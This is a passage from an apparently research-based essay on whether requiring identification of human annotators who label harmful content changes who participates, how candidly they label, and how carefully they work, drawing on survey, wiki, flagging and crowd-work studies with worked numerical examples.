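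Pseudonymous volunteers can do accurate work. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites an evaluation in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. There was no comparison group of named contributors, so we can't tell from this figure whether aliases helped.

### Required accounts and displayed names

When anonymity is reduced instead, studies more often find that people contribute less. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Mako Hill and Shaw, 2021) examined 136 cases in which wikis suddenly required people to log in to edit. An account doesn't need a real name, so contributors became pseudonymous. The requirement greatly reduced the proportion of low-quality edits, but a large majority of the edits it prevented were of higher quality.

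Requiring contributors to identify themselves can reduce the share of bad contributions while driving away mostly good ones. Suppose a wiki receives 90 good edits and 10 bad ones a day, and after it starts requiring identification it receives 50 good ones and 1 bad one. Bad edits fall from 10% of the total to about 2%, but 40 of the 49 lost edits were good. A developer who judged an identity check for annotators only by the error rate of the labels that still arrived would overlook the same kind of loss, because that rate doesn't count labels that were never submitted.

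The effects on wikis also appeared among people who already had accounts, so the trouble of creating one can't be the whole explanation. Some of the loss may still come from the inconvenience of logging in rather than concern about privacy. An identity check for annotators also involves both inconvenience and privacy, so someone who gives up halfway through a face scan may object to it or may just have a bad camera.

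Pu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Does Identity Disclosure Help or Hurt User Content Generation?*, studied a case closer to paid annotation, because the contributors were employees whose colleagues could see what they wrote. The marketing department of a large company in China ran an internal website where staff reviewed one another's cases in one section and answered questions in another. Staff were anonymous in both sections until the beginning of 2014, when the company chose one at random, the reviews, and started showing names there while keeping the answers anonymous.

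Employees then wrote fewer but longer reviews, and more but shorter answers. Pu and colleagues conclude that low-effort contributions moved from the named section to the anonymous one. Across the whole site, the volume of content rose and the effort per item fell. This seems to be partly because the site awarded a virtual point for each contribution and showed everyone's totals. An employee who wanted points but didn't want to be seen writing a hasty review could write a quick answer instead.

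If annotators can move between projects, a drop in participation on one project doesn't mean that they have stopped working. Outlier's annotators, for example, can refuse screen monitoring and still take unmonitored projects. If the monitored projects concern religion and the unmonitored ones concern medicine, the platform may keep all its annotators but lose some viewpoints on religion, and a manager who counted only active accounts wouldn't notice the loss.

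Earlier research doesn't settle how much participation should fall when people can be identified, or even whether it should fall. Pu and colleagues' review cites Leshed (2009), who found that removing anonymity greatly reduced the amount of content, and Huang and colleagues (2017), who found that linking a site to people's social networks increased the number of reviews. People may be happy for friends to see their restaurant reviews, but they are probably less willing to let friends see their judgement on whether a joke about Muslims is hateful.

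### What people who flag posts say

People who flag posts can explain what they avoid and why. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had flagged a social media post within the past month. The researchers prioritised members of marginalised groups, who tend to see more harmful content. Platforms currently hide a flagger's identity from the person who posted, so the interviewees were describing their experience of a mostly anonymous system.

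Only a minority of interviewees described retaliation. One student received insulting private messages after she criticised a post and flagged it, and she now routinely blocks such accounts. Her critical comment may have exposed her, rather than the flag. A few interviewees worried about the platform's staff. One feared that someone with bad intentions could take an entry-level job as a moderator, while another reassured herself that moderators were "way too busy" to check every account. Two others had few or no worries about their personal information.

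The interviewers also asked who should be able to see flags. Several people said everyone should. They mostly believed that platforms act when many users flag the same post, and one thought public flags would put pressure on platforms to respond. Others wanted only some people to see their flags. A professor preferred to show hers to a few close friends because some of her followers had "very different views". Another woman would have shown her flags only on some topics, since she could be "petty".

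If a platform made all flags public, it might lose the petty ones without much harm. Losing the professor's flags would matter more, because she is most likely to hold back where people disagree. We can't tell from the interviews how often this would happen, because everyone interviewed had flagged something recently, which left out people whom fear had stopped altogether. Many interviewees were more frustrated at being ignored by platforms than concerned about privacy. One had begun to "pick and choose" what to flag for that reason, which also lowers participation.

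Reporting can expose a person's private messages as well as their objection to a post. In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the people in a conversation can read it, so the company depends on them to report abuse, and their reports may have to include messages as evidence. WhatsApp sends moderators the last five messages from the conversation, and Facebook Messenger sends 30, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?* They interviewed 16 users of such services and asked most of them to imagine being harassed, since few had reported harassment themselves. They recruited partly through online privacy forums, so their participants may worry about privacy more than most users do.

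Participants rarely objected to the company knowing their account and device details, because they assumed it already had them. They worried more about a moderator linking those details to what they had said. One was willing to share an entire chat if the report was anonymous, but not if moderators could also see her email address and phone number. Some would not report at all if the risk seemed to outweigh the benefit. One woman might delete an abusive photo of herself sent in a private chat, but would report it in a group chat, where others could still see it.

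Most of them also trusted the platform's moderators more than the volunteer moderators of their own community. The platform's moderators were far away and could lose their jobs for misusing information, while the volunteers might be people they knew. Similarly, an annotator may mind a team leader seeing their label more than an engineer at the client's office seeing it. In that case, removing names from the file sent to the client would do little to increase participation.

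One participant pointed out that a platform that receives several reports of homophobia from the same person could infer that the person is gay. The inference would often be wrong, but a gay annotator in a hostile workplace or country has more reason to fear it than a straight one does. The annotators who know most about a kind of harm can therefore have the most to lose from labelling it under their names.

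It is unknown how many reports platforms lose because of such fears. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 47% of people who had experienced harassment did not report it, but they also cite earlier research in which a main reason for not reporting was that people thought it didn't work.

### When visibility makes people act

Being seen can also encourage people to take part. Researchers at Cornell University built EatSnap.Love, a simulated social network for food photos, and exposed nearly 300 participants to four bullying messages. According to Newswise, the site told some participants how large their audience was and notified them that others had been alerted each time they read a post or did anything else there. These participants were more likely to intervene than those without this information, because they felt accountable and personally responsible for flagging the bullying.

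An earlier study, reported by Medical Xpress (2015), supports this. It asked students how they would respond if they saw someone post embarrassing pictures of a friend without the friend's consent. Students were less likely to intervene when they felt anonymous and when there were more bystanders. How close they felt to the victim mattered most consistently. Because the students were responding to an imagined case, this is weaker evidence than the behaviour on EatSnap.Love.

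These results don't necessarily contradict the interviews. Visibility makes people feel more responsible, because others can see if they notice harm and do nothing, but it also makes acting riskier, because others can see what they did. On EatSnap.Love the risk was tiny, since the bullies were simulated and their insults were about food. Someone who flags a colleague's post about immigration may feel just as responsible but has to keep working with that colleague. Visibility should therefore raise participation when ignoring harm is embarrassing and acting is safe, and lower it when acting is dangerous.

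How responsible people feel also depends on what others appear to be doing. Users who see a flag on a post might leave it alone because they assume someone has already dealt with it, much as the students were less likely to act when there were more bystanders. But the flaggers who wanted public flags thought that each additional one would help, so they might add theirs to a post that already had several. A platform could learn which happens more often by showing the flag count to some users and not others.

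Visibility probably helps less with hired annotators. They are paid to judge particular items, so they have less reason than a bystander to assume that someone else will step in. Their employer can already see which items have no label, so they hardly need a reminder that others are watching. A visible label still carries the same risk, however. The Cornell result is therefore a better guide for products that rely on ordinary users to flag a chatbot's answers than for a labelling company. Even for those products, the developer could show that someone has seen an answer without showing how they judged it.

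### Crowd workers who stay but hide who they are

Paid annotators lose money if they leave, so some may stay and conceal information about themselves instead. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) describes a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, which kept 148 of 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. Nearly half of the workers said they had lied about their demographics, especially age, gender and education. They often lied when they thought a question invaded their privacy or someone might use the answer against them. Some worried that an employer would hold their education level against them, and others objected to giving their name, phone number or postcode.

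This evidence comes from a survey in which people admitted to lying in surveys, so their answers may be unreliable. Still, they had little reason to invent the habit, and those who distrust such questions most may not have taken part. Some workers may also lie to qualify for better-paid tasks rather than out of fear.

The workers were less troubled by a risk that was harder to see. Amazon attaches an ID to each worker's activity, including product reviews, and anyone who has the ID may be able to find the worker's full name and photographs with a simple search. Some workers knew about the IDs but said this hadn't changed their behaviour. Asking workers their age directly may therefore affect their behaviour more than an ID that could reveal their names. The paper suggests that employers with good reputations can at least partly reduce the lying by explaining why they need personal information.

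A false answer can be worse for a developer than a refusal. If an annotator leaves, the developer may at least notice that a group is small. But if a lesbian annotator stays and says she is straight, her labels count as evidence of what straight people think.

### What a missing group does to the labels

A small example shows how much turnout can matter. Suppose that a developer invites 1,000 annotators to judge the same set of jokes, and that 200 of them belong to a group that the jokes target. Members of this group call 80% of the jokes harmful, and the others call 30% harmful. (Some of that gap may reflect loyalty to the group, but assume that everyone reports what they think.) If nine in ten people from each group take part, the measured rate is

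0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 30% = 40%

Now suppose that the developer asks for identity documents, and that the targeted group's response falls from 90% to 45% while everyone else's stays at 90%. Only 90 members of the group remain, alongside 720 others. They are now 11.1% of the annotators instead of 20%, so the measured rate becomes

(90 × 80% + 720 × 30%) / 810 = 35.6%

The 4.4 percentage point drop occurs even though nobody changed their mind about any joke and the developer still has a seemingly healthy 810 annotators. If the developer takes a majority vote on each joke, even a small drop can reverse a close decision. Suppose 80% of the targeted group and 45% of the others find a joke harmful. If both groups respond at the same rate, 52% of annotators call it harmful. If the targeted group's response rate halves, only 48.9% do, and the joke passes.

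Whether 40% is the right answer depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to represent all 1,000 people needs the combined rate, but one who wants to know whether the jokes hurt the people they target should look at that group's rate of 80%. Identification wouldn't change the group's rate if the members who stayed were typical, but it would leave fewer people to estimate it from.

### When reweighting repairs the loss

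The usual remedy is to count labels from an underrepresented group more heavily. Each label's weight is the group's share of the people the developer wants to represent, divided by the group's share of the people who took part. Here the targeted group gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.111 = 1.8 and everyone else gets 0.80 / 0.889 = 0.9, which brings the weighted rate back to 40%. A developer can use the same weights when training a reward model, so the model's errors on the group's comparisons count for more.

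This works if the developer knows who belongs to the group and if the members who stayed would judge jokes the same way as those who left. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails. The group's response is 45% in every row.

| Who is in the data | Measured rate | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Members who stayed are typical, and everyone reports their group truthfully | 35.6% | 40% |
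| Members who stayed call only 70% of the jokes harmful | 34.4% | 38% |
| 30 of the 90 members say they don't belong to the group | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| 30 outsiders say they do belong | 35.6% | 37.5% |

In the second row, the members most upset by the jokes were also the most afraid of exposure. The 90 who left would have called 90% of the jokes harmful. Reweighting recovers only part of the loss because it replaces their missing labels with those of calmer members who stayed. No calculation on the remaining labels can reveal this, because they don't show how the members who left would have judged the jokes. The developer would need outside information, such as labels that members of the same group gave under stronger anonymity.

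False answers about group membership distort the corrected figure in both directions. When members hide their membership, as the Mechanical Turk survey suggests some would, their labels raise the rate for everyone else, while the labels of members who still disclose it represent the whole group. The corrected figure is then too high. When outsiders claim membership, for instance because they bought a member's account, their labels dilute the group's judgements and the figure is too low. The developer could see 41.6% in the first case or 37.5% in the second and have no reason to doubt either.

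Reweighting also becomes unreliable when very few members of a group remain, and impossible when none do. If only nine of the original 200 take part, each of their labels counts 20 times as much as a label from someone outside the group. If one of the nine was tired or misread the instructions, the group's estimated opinion could move by as much as 11 percentage points. By a common approximation, the 729 annotators in that dataset would give about as much information on each joke as 188 equally weighted ones.

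To calculate the weights, the developer has to ask about the trait that made people want to stay away. If gay annotators left because they feared exposure, a question about sexual orientation may drive out more of them, and a truthful answer makes those who stay easier to identify. The developer could ask about age and region instead, but these would help only if they captured the difference between the people who left and those who stayed. A gay man of 30 in the North would get the same weight as a straight man of the same age and region.

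## Whether identifiable annotators give different answers

Annotators who stay may still change their labels if someone could trace the labels to them. The annotator in the earlier example privately finds a joke about a religion harmless but marks it hateful. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people misreport in surveys, describes three motives that could explain this. She may fear a material cost, such as losing work. She may care about her social image and not want a team leader to think she is a bigot. Or she may not want to see herself as someone who laughs at such jokes. Anonymity could remove the first two motives but not the third, because she would still know what she answered.

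### An audience with known views

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how people's opinions change when they expect to have to justify them. They randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked them about four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty.

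Two groups were not accountable to anyone. The researchers told them that nobody could trace their answers and that another institution would analyse the data, and asked them to write a five-digit code of their choice instead of their name. The other six groups signed their names and expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about that person's views, some heard that the person was consistently liberal, and others heard that the person was consistently conservative. In each condition, one group wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies and the other rated the policies first.

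The opinion scale ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal opinions. Coders scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric got a 1, while someone torn between disgust at terrible crimes and fear of executing an innocent person got a 3.

| Audience | Opinion (wrote first) | Opinion (rated first) | Complexity (wrote first) | Complexity (rated first) |
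|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who wrote down their thoughts before giving a rating shifted their ratings towards an audience whose views they knew, by 0.69 points for a liberal audience and 0.43 for a conservative one. Tetlock and colleagues think the shift towards the conservative audience was smaller because most participants were liberal. When people who wrote first didn't know the audience's views, their ratings hardly shifted on average, but they considered more sides of each issue, as if preparing for objections from any direction. People who rated first neither shifted their ratings nor considered more sides. Among them, those who were accountable had simpler thoughts than those who weren't, and seem to have spent the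 time defending their ratings.

Everyone who expected a conversation had signed their name. But among participants who wrote first, the average opinion of those with an unknown audience differed from the anonymous group's by only 0.12 points. Being identifiable therefore seems to have mattered much less than knowing what the listener wanted to hear. However, the averages could hide people moving in opposite directions, and the listener was another study participant, with no power over anyone's income.

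Tetlock and colleagues had thought that people might shift almost automatically, as an easy way to avoid trouble. If so, people who rated first should have shifted too, since they already knew about the audience. But any shift they showed could be explained by chance. The researchers then adjusted for the liberal and conservative thoughts that each person had written in notes they believed were confidential. This reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. So participants had partly persuaded themselves by imagining the other person's point of view, and partly stated opinions that their own notes didn't support.

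Candour is harder to define when an annotator has persuaded herself of the label she gives. The label matches her own judgement, but she would have judged differently alone. Ghafouri and colleagues describe research in which people hold many conflicting considerations about a political topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A known audience could change which ones come to mind. If so, the annotator may have no single private verdict for the audience to distort.

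Labelling one item may take only seconds, which leaves little time for this kind of persuasion, but an annotator who works under the same reviewer for weeks can learn what the reviewer thinks. Annotators who must write a reason before choosing a label may also have more opportunity to shift towards the reviewer's view, while those who write it afterwards may only defend the label they chose. These are guesses based on an experiment about policy opinions.

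It would also be hard to identify the affected annotators by asking how they feel. Accountable participants were more nervous than the others but also had more fun, and socially anxious people were no more likely to shift their answers.

### Admitting to cheating

Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, asked 155 undergraduates about an embarrassing behaviour, cheating, and had independent information about whether 79 of them had cheated. Some students answered anonymously, while others answered under confidentiality, which meant the researchers could identify them. Of the students who had cheated, 74% admitted it under anonymity and 25% under confidentiality. Telling students that a behaviour was common or rare made no difference.

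Confidentiality is roughly what a labelling company can offer annotators whose identities it has checked. The 25% figure therefore comes from people in much the same position as those annotators, not from people whose names were public.

Critics have objected that the question did not ask about the incident the researchers had observed, and that people tend to answer yes to yes/no questions. Perhaps the anonymous students read less carefully and so said yes more often. For this alone to raise admissions from 25% to 74%, about 65% of the cheaters who would otherwise have said no (0.49 / 0.75) would have to say yes regardless of the truth.

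Normally the researchers could test for this by counting how many students who were not observed cheating also said yes. But the question wasn't about the observed incident, so some of those students might have been truthfully reporting another occasion. The percentages are also imprecise because there were at most 79 cheaters across both conditions. Anonymity probably made students more candid, but by an uncertain amount.

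### How much people misreport

Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that compared people's answers with records about the same individuals. The errors mostly ran in one direction, which would not happen if they were random. People who had done something disreputable often denied it, while people who hadn't done it rarely claimed they had. The reverse was true of respectable behaviour such as voting, which people who hadn't done it often claimed to have done.

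The amount of misreporting varied widely. Of the Ugandan businesses that evaded tax, 85% denied it. People also reported less than half of the actual social security fraud and of the cheating in some experiments. By contrast, Norwegians' answers about whether they had voted matched official records 96% of the time over five decades of surveys, and people reported their education fairly accurately.

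Having a live interviewer made a small difference in one Norwegian experiment, which randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web survey. On the telephone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web. Only 0.3% falsely denied voting in either group.

Harm labels can't be checked in the same way, because there is no record of what an annotator privately thinks about a joke. Bursztyn and colleagues have the same problem with racist and xenophobic attitudes. They find evidence of misreporting but can't compare each person's answer with what that person really thinks. Almost all of the figures above also concern people's own behaviour, so labelling a rude joke is probably more like answering a question about voting than one about tax fraud. In a country that jails its critics, labelling a joke about the president might be more like answering the question about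 tax fraud.

### Promises and indirect questions

A developer could promise annotators anonymity, but Bursztyn and colleagues, in their review, call the evidence on privacy limited. People seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when researchers assure them of anonymity, but hiding players' identities from the experimenter had no significant effect in an experiment with games about sharing money. A promise of anonymity works only if people believe it. Repeating it too often can make them suspect that the question is dangerous, so Bursztyn and colleagues advise against stressing it.

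Researchers have also developed survey methods that hide each person's answer. In a list experiment, for instance, a developer could show half of its annotators three uncontroversial posts and ask how many are harmful, without asking which. The other half would see the same three posts plus one that criticises the government. If the first group's average is 1.2 and the second group's is 1.5, about 30% of annotators consider the political post harmful. The developer can't tell what any one annotator thinks of that post, unless someone who saw it counted none or all four as harmful.

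List experiments usually produce higher estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions. Some of the difference may come from confusion rather than greater honesty. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked the method against individual records, and in both it was less accurate than a direct question. Among the Ugandan businesses, the false positive rate for tax evasion was about 18% with lists and 5% with a direct question.

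Another method, randomised response, adds chance to the answer. A respondent might toss a coin in private, answer truthfully if it lands heads, and say yes if it lands tails. If 20 people out of 100 say no, they must come from the 50 or so who got heads, so about 30 of those 50, or 60%, have done what the question asks about. On average, the method raises admissions of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points, but it performs poorly in many settings when checked against records. In one set of experiments, more than 79% of respondents said they had fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to make them completely anonymous. Annotators who have just had their faces scanned may be at least as sceptical.

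Some researchers ask respondents what other people think, hoping the answers will indirectly reveal the respondents' own views. This is risky for harm labels because annotators may expect others to be hurt more than they are themselves, as they did with the AI-generated images.

### Which way harm labels might move

In a survey about cheating, it is fairly obvious which answer makes a person look good. With harm labels it depends on the audience. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a respondent who weighs the discomfort of misreporting against the cost of breaking a norm. A simple way to write this for a harm rating is to suppose that the annotator chooses the label y that minimises

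(y − v)² + k(y − N)²

where v is her private view, N is the rating she thinks the audience expects, and k is how much that audience matters to her. The best choice is

y = (v + kN) / (1 + k)

When an annotator has no audience, k is zero and she reports her own view. The table applies the formula to an annotator who privately rates a post 3 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The values of N and k are invented, and no experiment on harm labels has tested the predicted directions.

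| Audience | N | k | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 3.0 |
| A reviewer who rewards caution | 5 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| A community that dislikes censorship | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| A government that punishes criticism, if the post criticises it | 5 | 2 | 4.3 |
| The cautious reviewer and the community together | 5 and 1 | 0.5 each | 3.0 |

Pressure from a reviewer is the easiest kind to support with annotators' own accounts. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers about labelling misogynistic tweets. Most put the instructions ahead of their own opinions because they feared that the requester would reject their work and refuse to pay. One said that she followed the requester's rules even though she didn't always think the result was hate speech. Another said that being subjective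 was "a big no-no". One experienced worker felt secure enough to take his own view and would leave a task that conflicted with his values.

These workers did not need to give their names to feel this pressure. A requester who can reject work from a coded account can punish an unwelcome label without knowing who gave it. Replacing names with codes might therefore protect an annotator's reputation but leave her just as worried about her pay.

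Requesters can also make annotators less cautious. One worker said that past tasks had conditioned her to expect "true hate speech" to involve something like a call to violence. If she applies that narrow definition to a new project, she will probably mark less content as harmful than a cautious reviewer would want.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also collected labels from 109 workers and compared them with experts' labels. Workers who scored higher on a measure of moral integrity, the wish to act in public as one does in private, agreed less with the experts. The researchers suggest that agreement required people to suppress their own values. This is only one interpretation of a correlation, but it should concern developers who want annotators' own opinions and select annotators by how well they match an answer key.

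Several of the interviewees valued free speech highly and were reluctant to call a tweet hateful unless it was threatening or clearly aimed at a group. They seemed to be stating their own beliefs. Someone who disagreed with a community of such people could still feel pressure from it if they expected others to see their labels.

Under a government that punishes criticism, an identifiable annotator might exaggerate the harm in an attack on the government and play down the harm in an attack on its opponents, so the direction of the bias would depend on the post as well as the audience. Quirk's *Survey approach gleans truer responses to dangerous questions* summarises a study in The China Quarterly in which stated support for the Chinese Communist Party fell sharply when researchers used a list experiment. Confusion about the lists could account for some of the drop, but the result is consistent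 with people hiding opposition when asked directly.

In the last row of the table, the pressures from the two audiences cancel out, and the annotator gives the same label she would have given in private. Pressures could also cancel out across a whole workforce. If half the annotators fear the reviewer and half fear their community, the average stays at 3.0 while every individual label is off by about 0.7, which would look like ordinary disagreement. A developer studying named and anonymous annotators would therefore have to compare the spread of labels and the results on particular topics as well as the overall harm rate.

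### Group loyalty without an obvious audience

Anonymity cannot make annotators neutral if their private judgements are partisan. Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, tested for such partisanship in five preregistered experiments. Each included 310 to 320 Americans, split about equally between two sides of an issue.

Participants read a short news story followed by 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments, and flagged any they found offensive and would normally want to report. For example, one abusive comment called the target group vermin, and one critical comment complained that the group focused on the wrong issues. The researchers kept the wording essentially the same and changed only which side the comments attacked. Each participant saw attacks on only one side in the first four experiments and on both sides in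 the last.

| Issue | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 50.5% | 43.8% | 6.7 |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 7.9 |
| Abortion, one side attacked | 65.4% | 53.7% | 11.7 |
| Abortion, both sides attacked | 60.4% | 56.6% | 3.8 |

Participants flagged fewer than 5% of critical comments in every experiment, so they distinguished abuse from criticism. But they were more lenient toward abuse aimed at the other side. In the experiment on political parties, only Republicans showed this bias. They flagged 54.9% of abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged the two at about the same rate.

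The participants came from Prolific, where researchers normally see a code instead of a name, and flagged comments in a mock feed. Their friends and colleagues couldn't see what they flagged, and no real commenter could retaliate. The bias appeared anyway, so hiding annotators' names is unlikely to remove it.

Enock and colleagues never varied anonymity, so identifying annotators might change the size of the gap. Annotators might become more partisan if their own side could see their flags, or less partisan if they expected a reviewer to check for double standards. In the second case, anonymity would make the labels worse. Participants had also confirmed which side they were on shortly before they started flagging, which may have strengthened their loyalty. A labelling project that asks about politics or religion could put those questions at the end.

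Some of this bias may be sincere. Enock and colleagues cite an older experiment in which Americans watched the same video of a protest. Republicans favoured police intervention more than Democrats did when they believed the protesters were liberals opposing military recruitment. The difference reversed when people believed the protesters were conservatives opposing an abortion clinic. If people really perceive an insult to their own side as worse, their labels are honest, and a developer who wants to represent their views should keep them. The bias is still a problem, though, for a developer who wants to apply one rule to everybody.

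Annotators can also sympathize with groups other than their own. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), transgender women were especially sensitive to hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people, while atheists and young adults tended to underestimate hate against people with impaired hearing or sight. Matching annotators to targets by a single shared trait would miss these patterns.

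The make-up of the workforce determines how much this bias affects the combined labels. Take the flagging rates from the abortion experiment in which participants saw attacks on one side, and suppose that 80% of a developer's annotators support abortion rights. They and their colleagues would flag

0.80 × 65.4% + 0.20 × 53.7% = 63.1%

of the abuse against women who support abortion rights, but only 56.0% of matching abuse against women who oppose abortion. With equal numbers on each side, the rates would be the same. Losing one side of a dispute can therefore make the labels partisan without anybody lying.

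Changing what annotators see may help more than changing whether they are anonymous. The gap on abortion was 11.7 points in one experiment and 3.8 points in another where both sides were attacked in the same feed. The experiments had different participants, so the difference is not a precise estimate of the effect. But a developer could cheaply mix the targets of attacks within each batch, whatever it decides about anonymity.

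### Asking annotators to explain where they stand

Another response to partisan or personal judgements is to record where they come from. *Label from Somewhere* calls this reflexive annotating. Thirty Prolific workers described their ethnicity, gender and abilities, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, highlighted the passages that mattered to them, linked each passage to a part of their identity, and wrote a short explanation. The work took 32 minutes on average for two texts.

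The explanations included information that a demographic form would miss. One Black woman drew on her gender when she judged the job advertisement and on her ethnicity when she judged the skincare advertisement. Another woman first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent non-native speakers. A developer could use such explanations to tell whether two annotators disagree about values or only noticed different sentences.

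Annotators also have more to hide when they write these notes. In follow-up interviews with five of the workers, one said she felt uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she was reassured that Prolific wouldn't pass it on. Another felt freer because he could type his answers alone at his computer. A third found it awkward to admit that being white had given her advantages. Other workers wrote almost nothing, in one case only the word "Women", which the study interprets as choosing not to invest more effort or emotion. It also acknowledges that some people may have been pretending to reflect.

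Reflection could itself push annotators towards an expected answer, as may have happened in the experiment by Munir and colleagues. *Label from Somewhere* had no comparison group and dealt with fairness, so it can't show whether reflection makes harm labels more candid or only more elaborate.

The policy experiment by Tetlock and colleagues suggests that anonymity may matter a lot for reflexive annotating, which asks people to rate first and explain afterwards. In the experiment, accountable participants wrote simpler and more defensive thoughts when they had rated first, but participants who were not accountable showed no such effect. Anonymous annotators might therefore use the explanation to reconsider a label, as the woman with the job advertisement did, while named annotators might use it mainly to defend one.

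But a truthful explanation can identify an annotator even if they work under a code. *Label from Somewhere* suggests reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complicated material, which would reduce the number of explanations. However, annotators have the most reason to worry about who will read their explanations of that material. A developer could let annotators reflect in private and submit only the label, but would then lose the explanations the method is meant to collect.

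## Whether anonymous annotators work less carefully

Anonymity can also make labels worse. People who expect to justify an answer have a reason to think about it first, and anonymity can remove that reason. An annotator who believes that nobody can connect her to a label may satisfice: she may skim a long chatbot answer, guess at a drug dose or miss the second meaning of a joke. The developer would then learn little about what she thinks from her labels, even though they would be free of social pressure.

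Ong and Weiss collected extra admissions of cheating from anonymous students, but critics pointed out that carelessness can look the same as honesty. A researcher has to know what people actually did to tell the two apart.

### Counting websites and sweets

In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (2012), Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues reported three experiments in which they secretly recorded something participants did and then asked about it in a questionnaire. Some participants gave their names, while others answered anonymously.

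| Participants | What they reported | Average error when named | Average error when anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 students | Websites visited | 0.70 | 1.67 |
| 89 students | Sweets eaten | 5.28 | 10.44 |
| 86 teenagers | Sweets eaten | 0.71 | 1.80 |

These are mean absolute errors, so reporting two sweets too many counts the same as reporting two too few. In each experiment, the anonymous group's error was about twice the named group's or more.

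Late in the questionnaire, the anonymous participants were also more likely to choose the same point on the scale for one question after another, which survey researchers treat as a sign of satisficing. This supports the idea that they had stopped trying, because someone who wants to hide an embarrassing fact has no obvious reason to start giving identical answers near the end. An annotator's shift can last much longer than a questionnaire, so there is more time for this to happen.

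The samples were small, with roughly 40 people per condition, and the result for teenagers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). In the second experiment, students who gave their names may also have eaten fewer sweets, which would have left them fewer to remember. If everyone misjudged their total by a quarter, a student who ate 21 sweets would be off by about 5, and one who ate 42 by about 10. That is close to the recorded difference, even though both students were equally careful. The experiment with websites is better evidence, unless being identified also changed how people browsed.

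All three results are in the same direction, which makes them harder to dismiss together than any one alone. But participants had little reason to lie about how many websites they had visited, so giving their names could make them more careful with almost no loss of candour. The same may not be true of an annotator who has to judge a joke about her employer's religion.

Recalling a number also differs from judging harm. There is a correct number of sweets, and people who try harder usually get closer to it. Effort also helps when an annotator checks a drug dose or looks for a dangerous step in a long set of instructions. It probably helps less with a one-line insult, which most people understand at once. Anonymous annotators should therefore lose more accuracy on long or technical material than on short, openly offensive posts, though no one has tested this on harm labels.

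### Careless labels and slanted labels

Lelkes and colleagues measured how far each person's answer was from the truth. Developers often care more about the average of several labels, and some kinds of error shrink when they take an average. Let b be a slant that all annotators share, for instance because they want to please the same reviewer, and let s be the typical size of the errors that differ from person to person. If those individual errors are independent, the typical error of an average of n labels is

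√(b² + s²/n)

Collecting more labels reduces the second term but not the first. The table uses invented numbers on a five-point scale. In it, named annotators are careful but share a slant (b = 0.5, s = 1), while anonymous annotators are careless but have no slant (b = 0, s = 1.5).

| Labels per item | Typical error, named | Typical error, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
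| 20 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

A test like the one with websites corresponds to the first row, where the named group does better. A developer who collects twenty labels on each item would get better results from the anonymous group, even though its individual labels are poorer. Many developers can't afford twenty labels, but a reward model also learns from similar items, so some individual errors can cancel out even when each item has only one label.

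This calculation underestimates the damage from careless annotators if they all make the same mistake. Suppose that 55% of annotators would call a post harmful after reading it properly, but a fifth of the workforce marks everything "harmless" because that button is the quickest to reach. If those people are otherwise typical, the measured rate is 0.80 × 55% = 44%, and the majority verdict changes to "harmless". Such undifferentiated answers do less damage in comparisons of two outputs, provided that the developer shuffles which output appears on the left. Someone who always clicks left then votes for each output about half the time, much like an annotator who answers at random.

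### Crowd workers who could see each other

Several experiments with paid crowd workers tested whether people try harder when they know something about a co-worker. In Huang and Fu's *Motivating crowds using social facilitation and social transparency* (2013), workers labeled images. Those who could compare their labels with another worker's produced more labels, and those who also shared demographic information produced more still. This greater output doesn't show that they worked more carefully, since an annotator can also get through more chatbot answers by hurrying.

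In related work, the two researchers paired otherwise anonymous workers, varied how they were paid, and measured their performance. Workers who were asked to share details such as their name and nationality with their partner performed significantly better. When pay depended only on the pair's joint result, a worker could let the partner do the work, which psychologists call social loafing. Sharing personal details could offset this, apparently because workers felt accountable to their teammate. When pay depended on how far a worker outperformed their partner, sharing these details seemed to give workers more reason to win.

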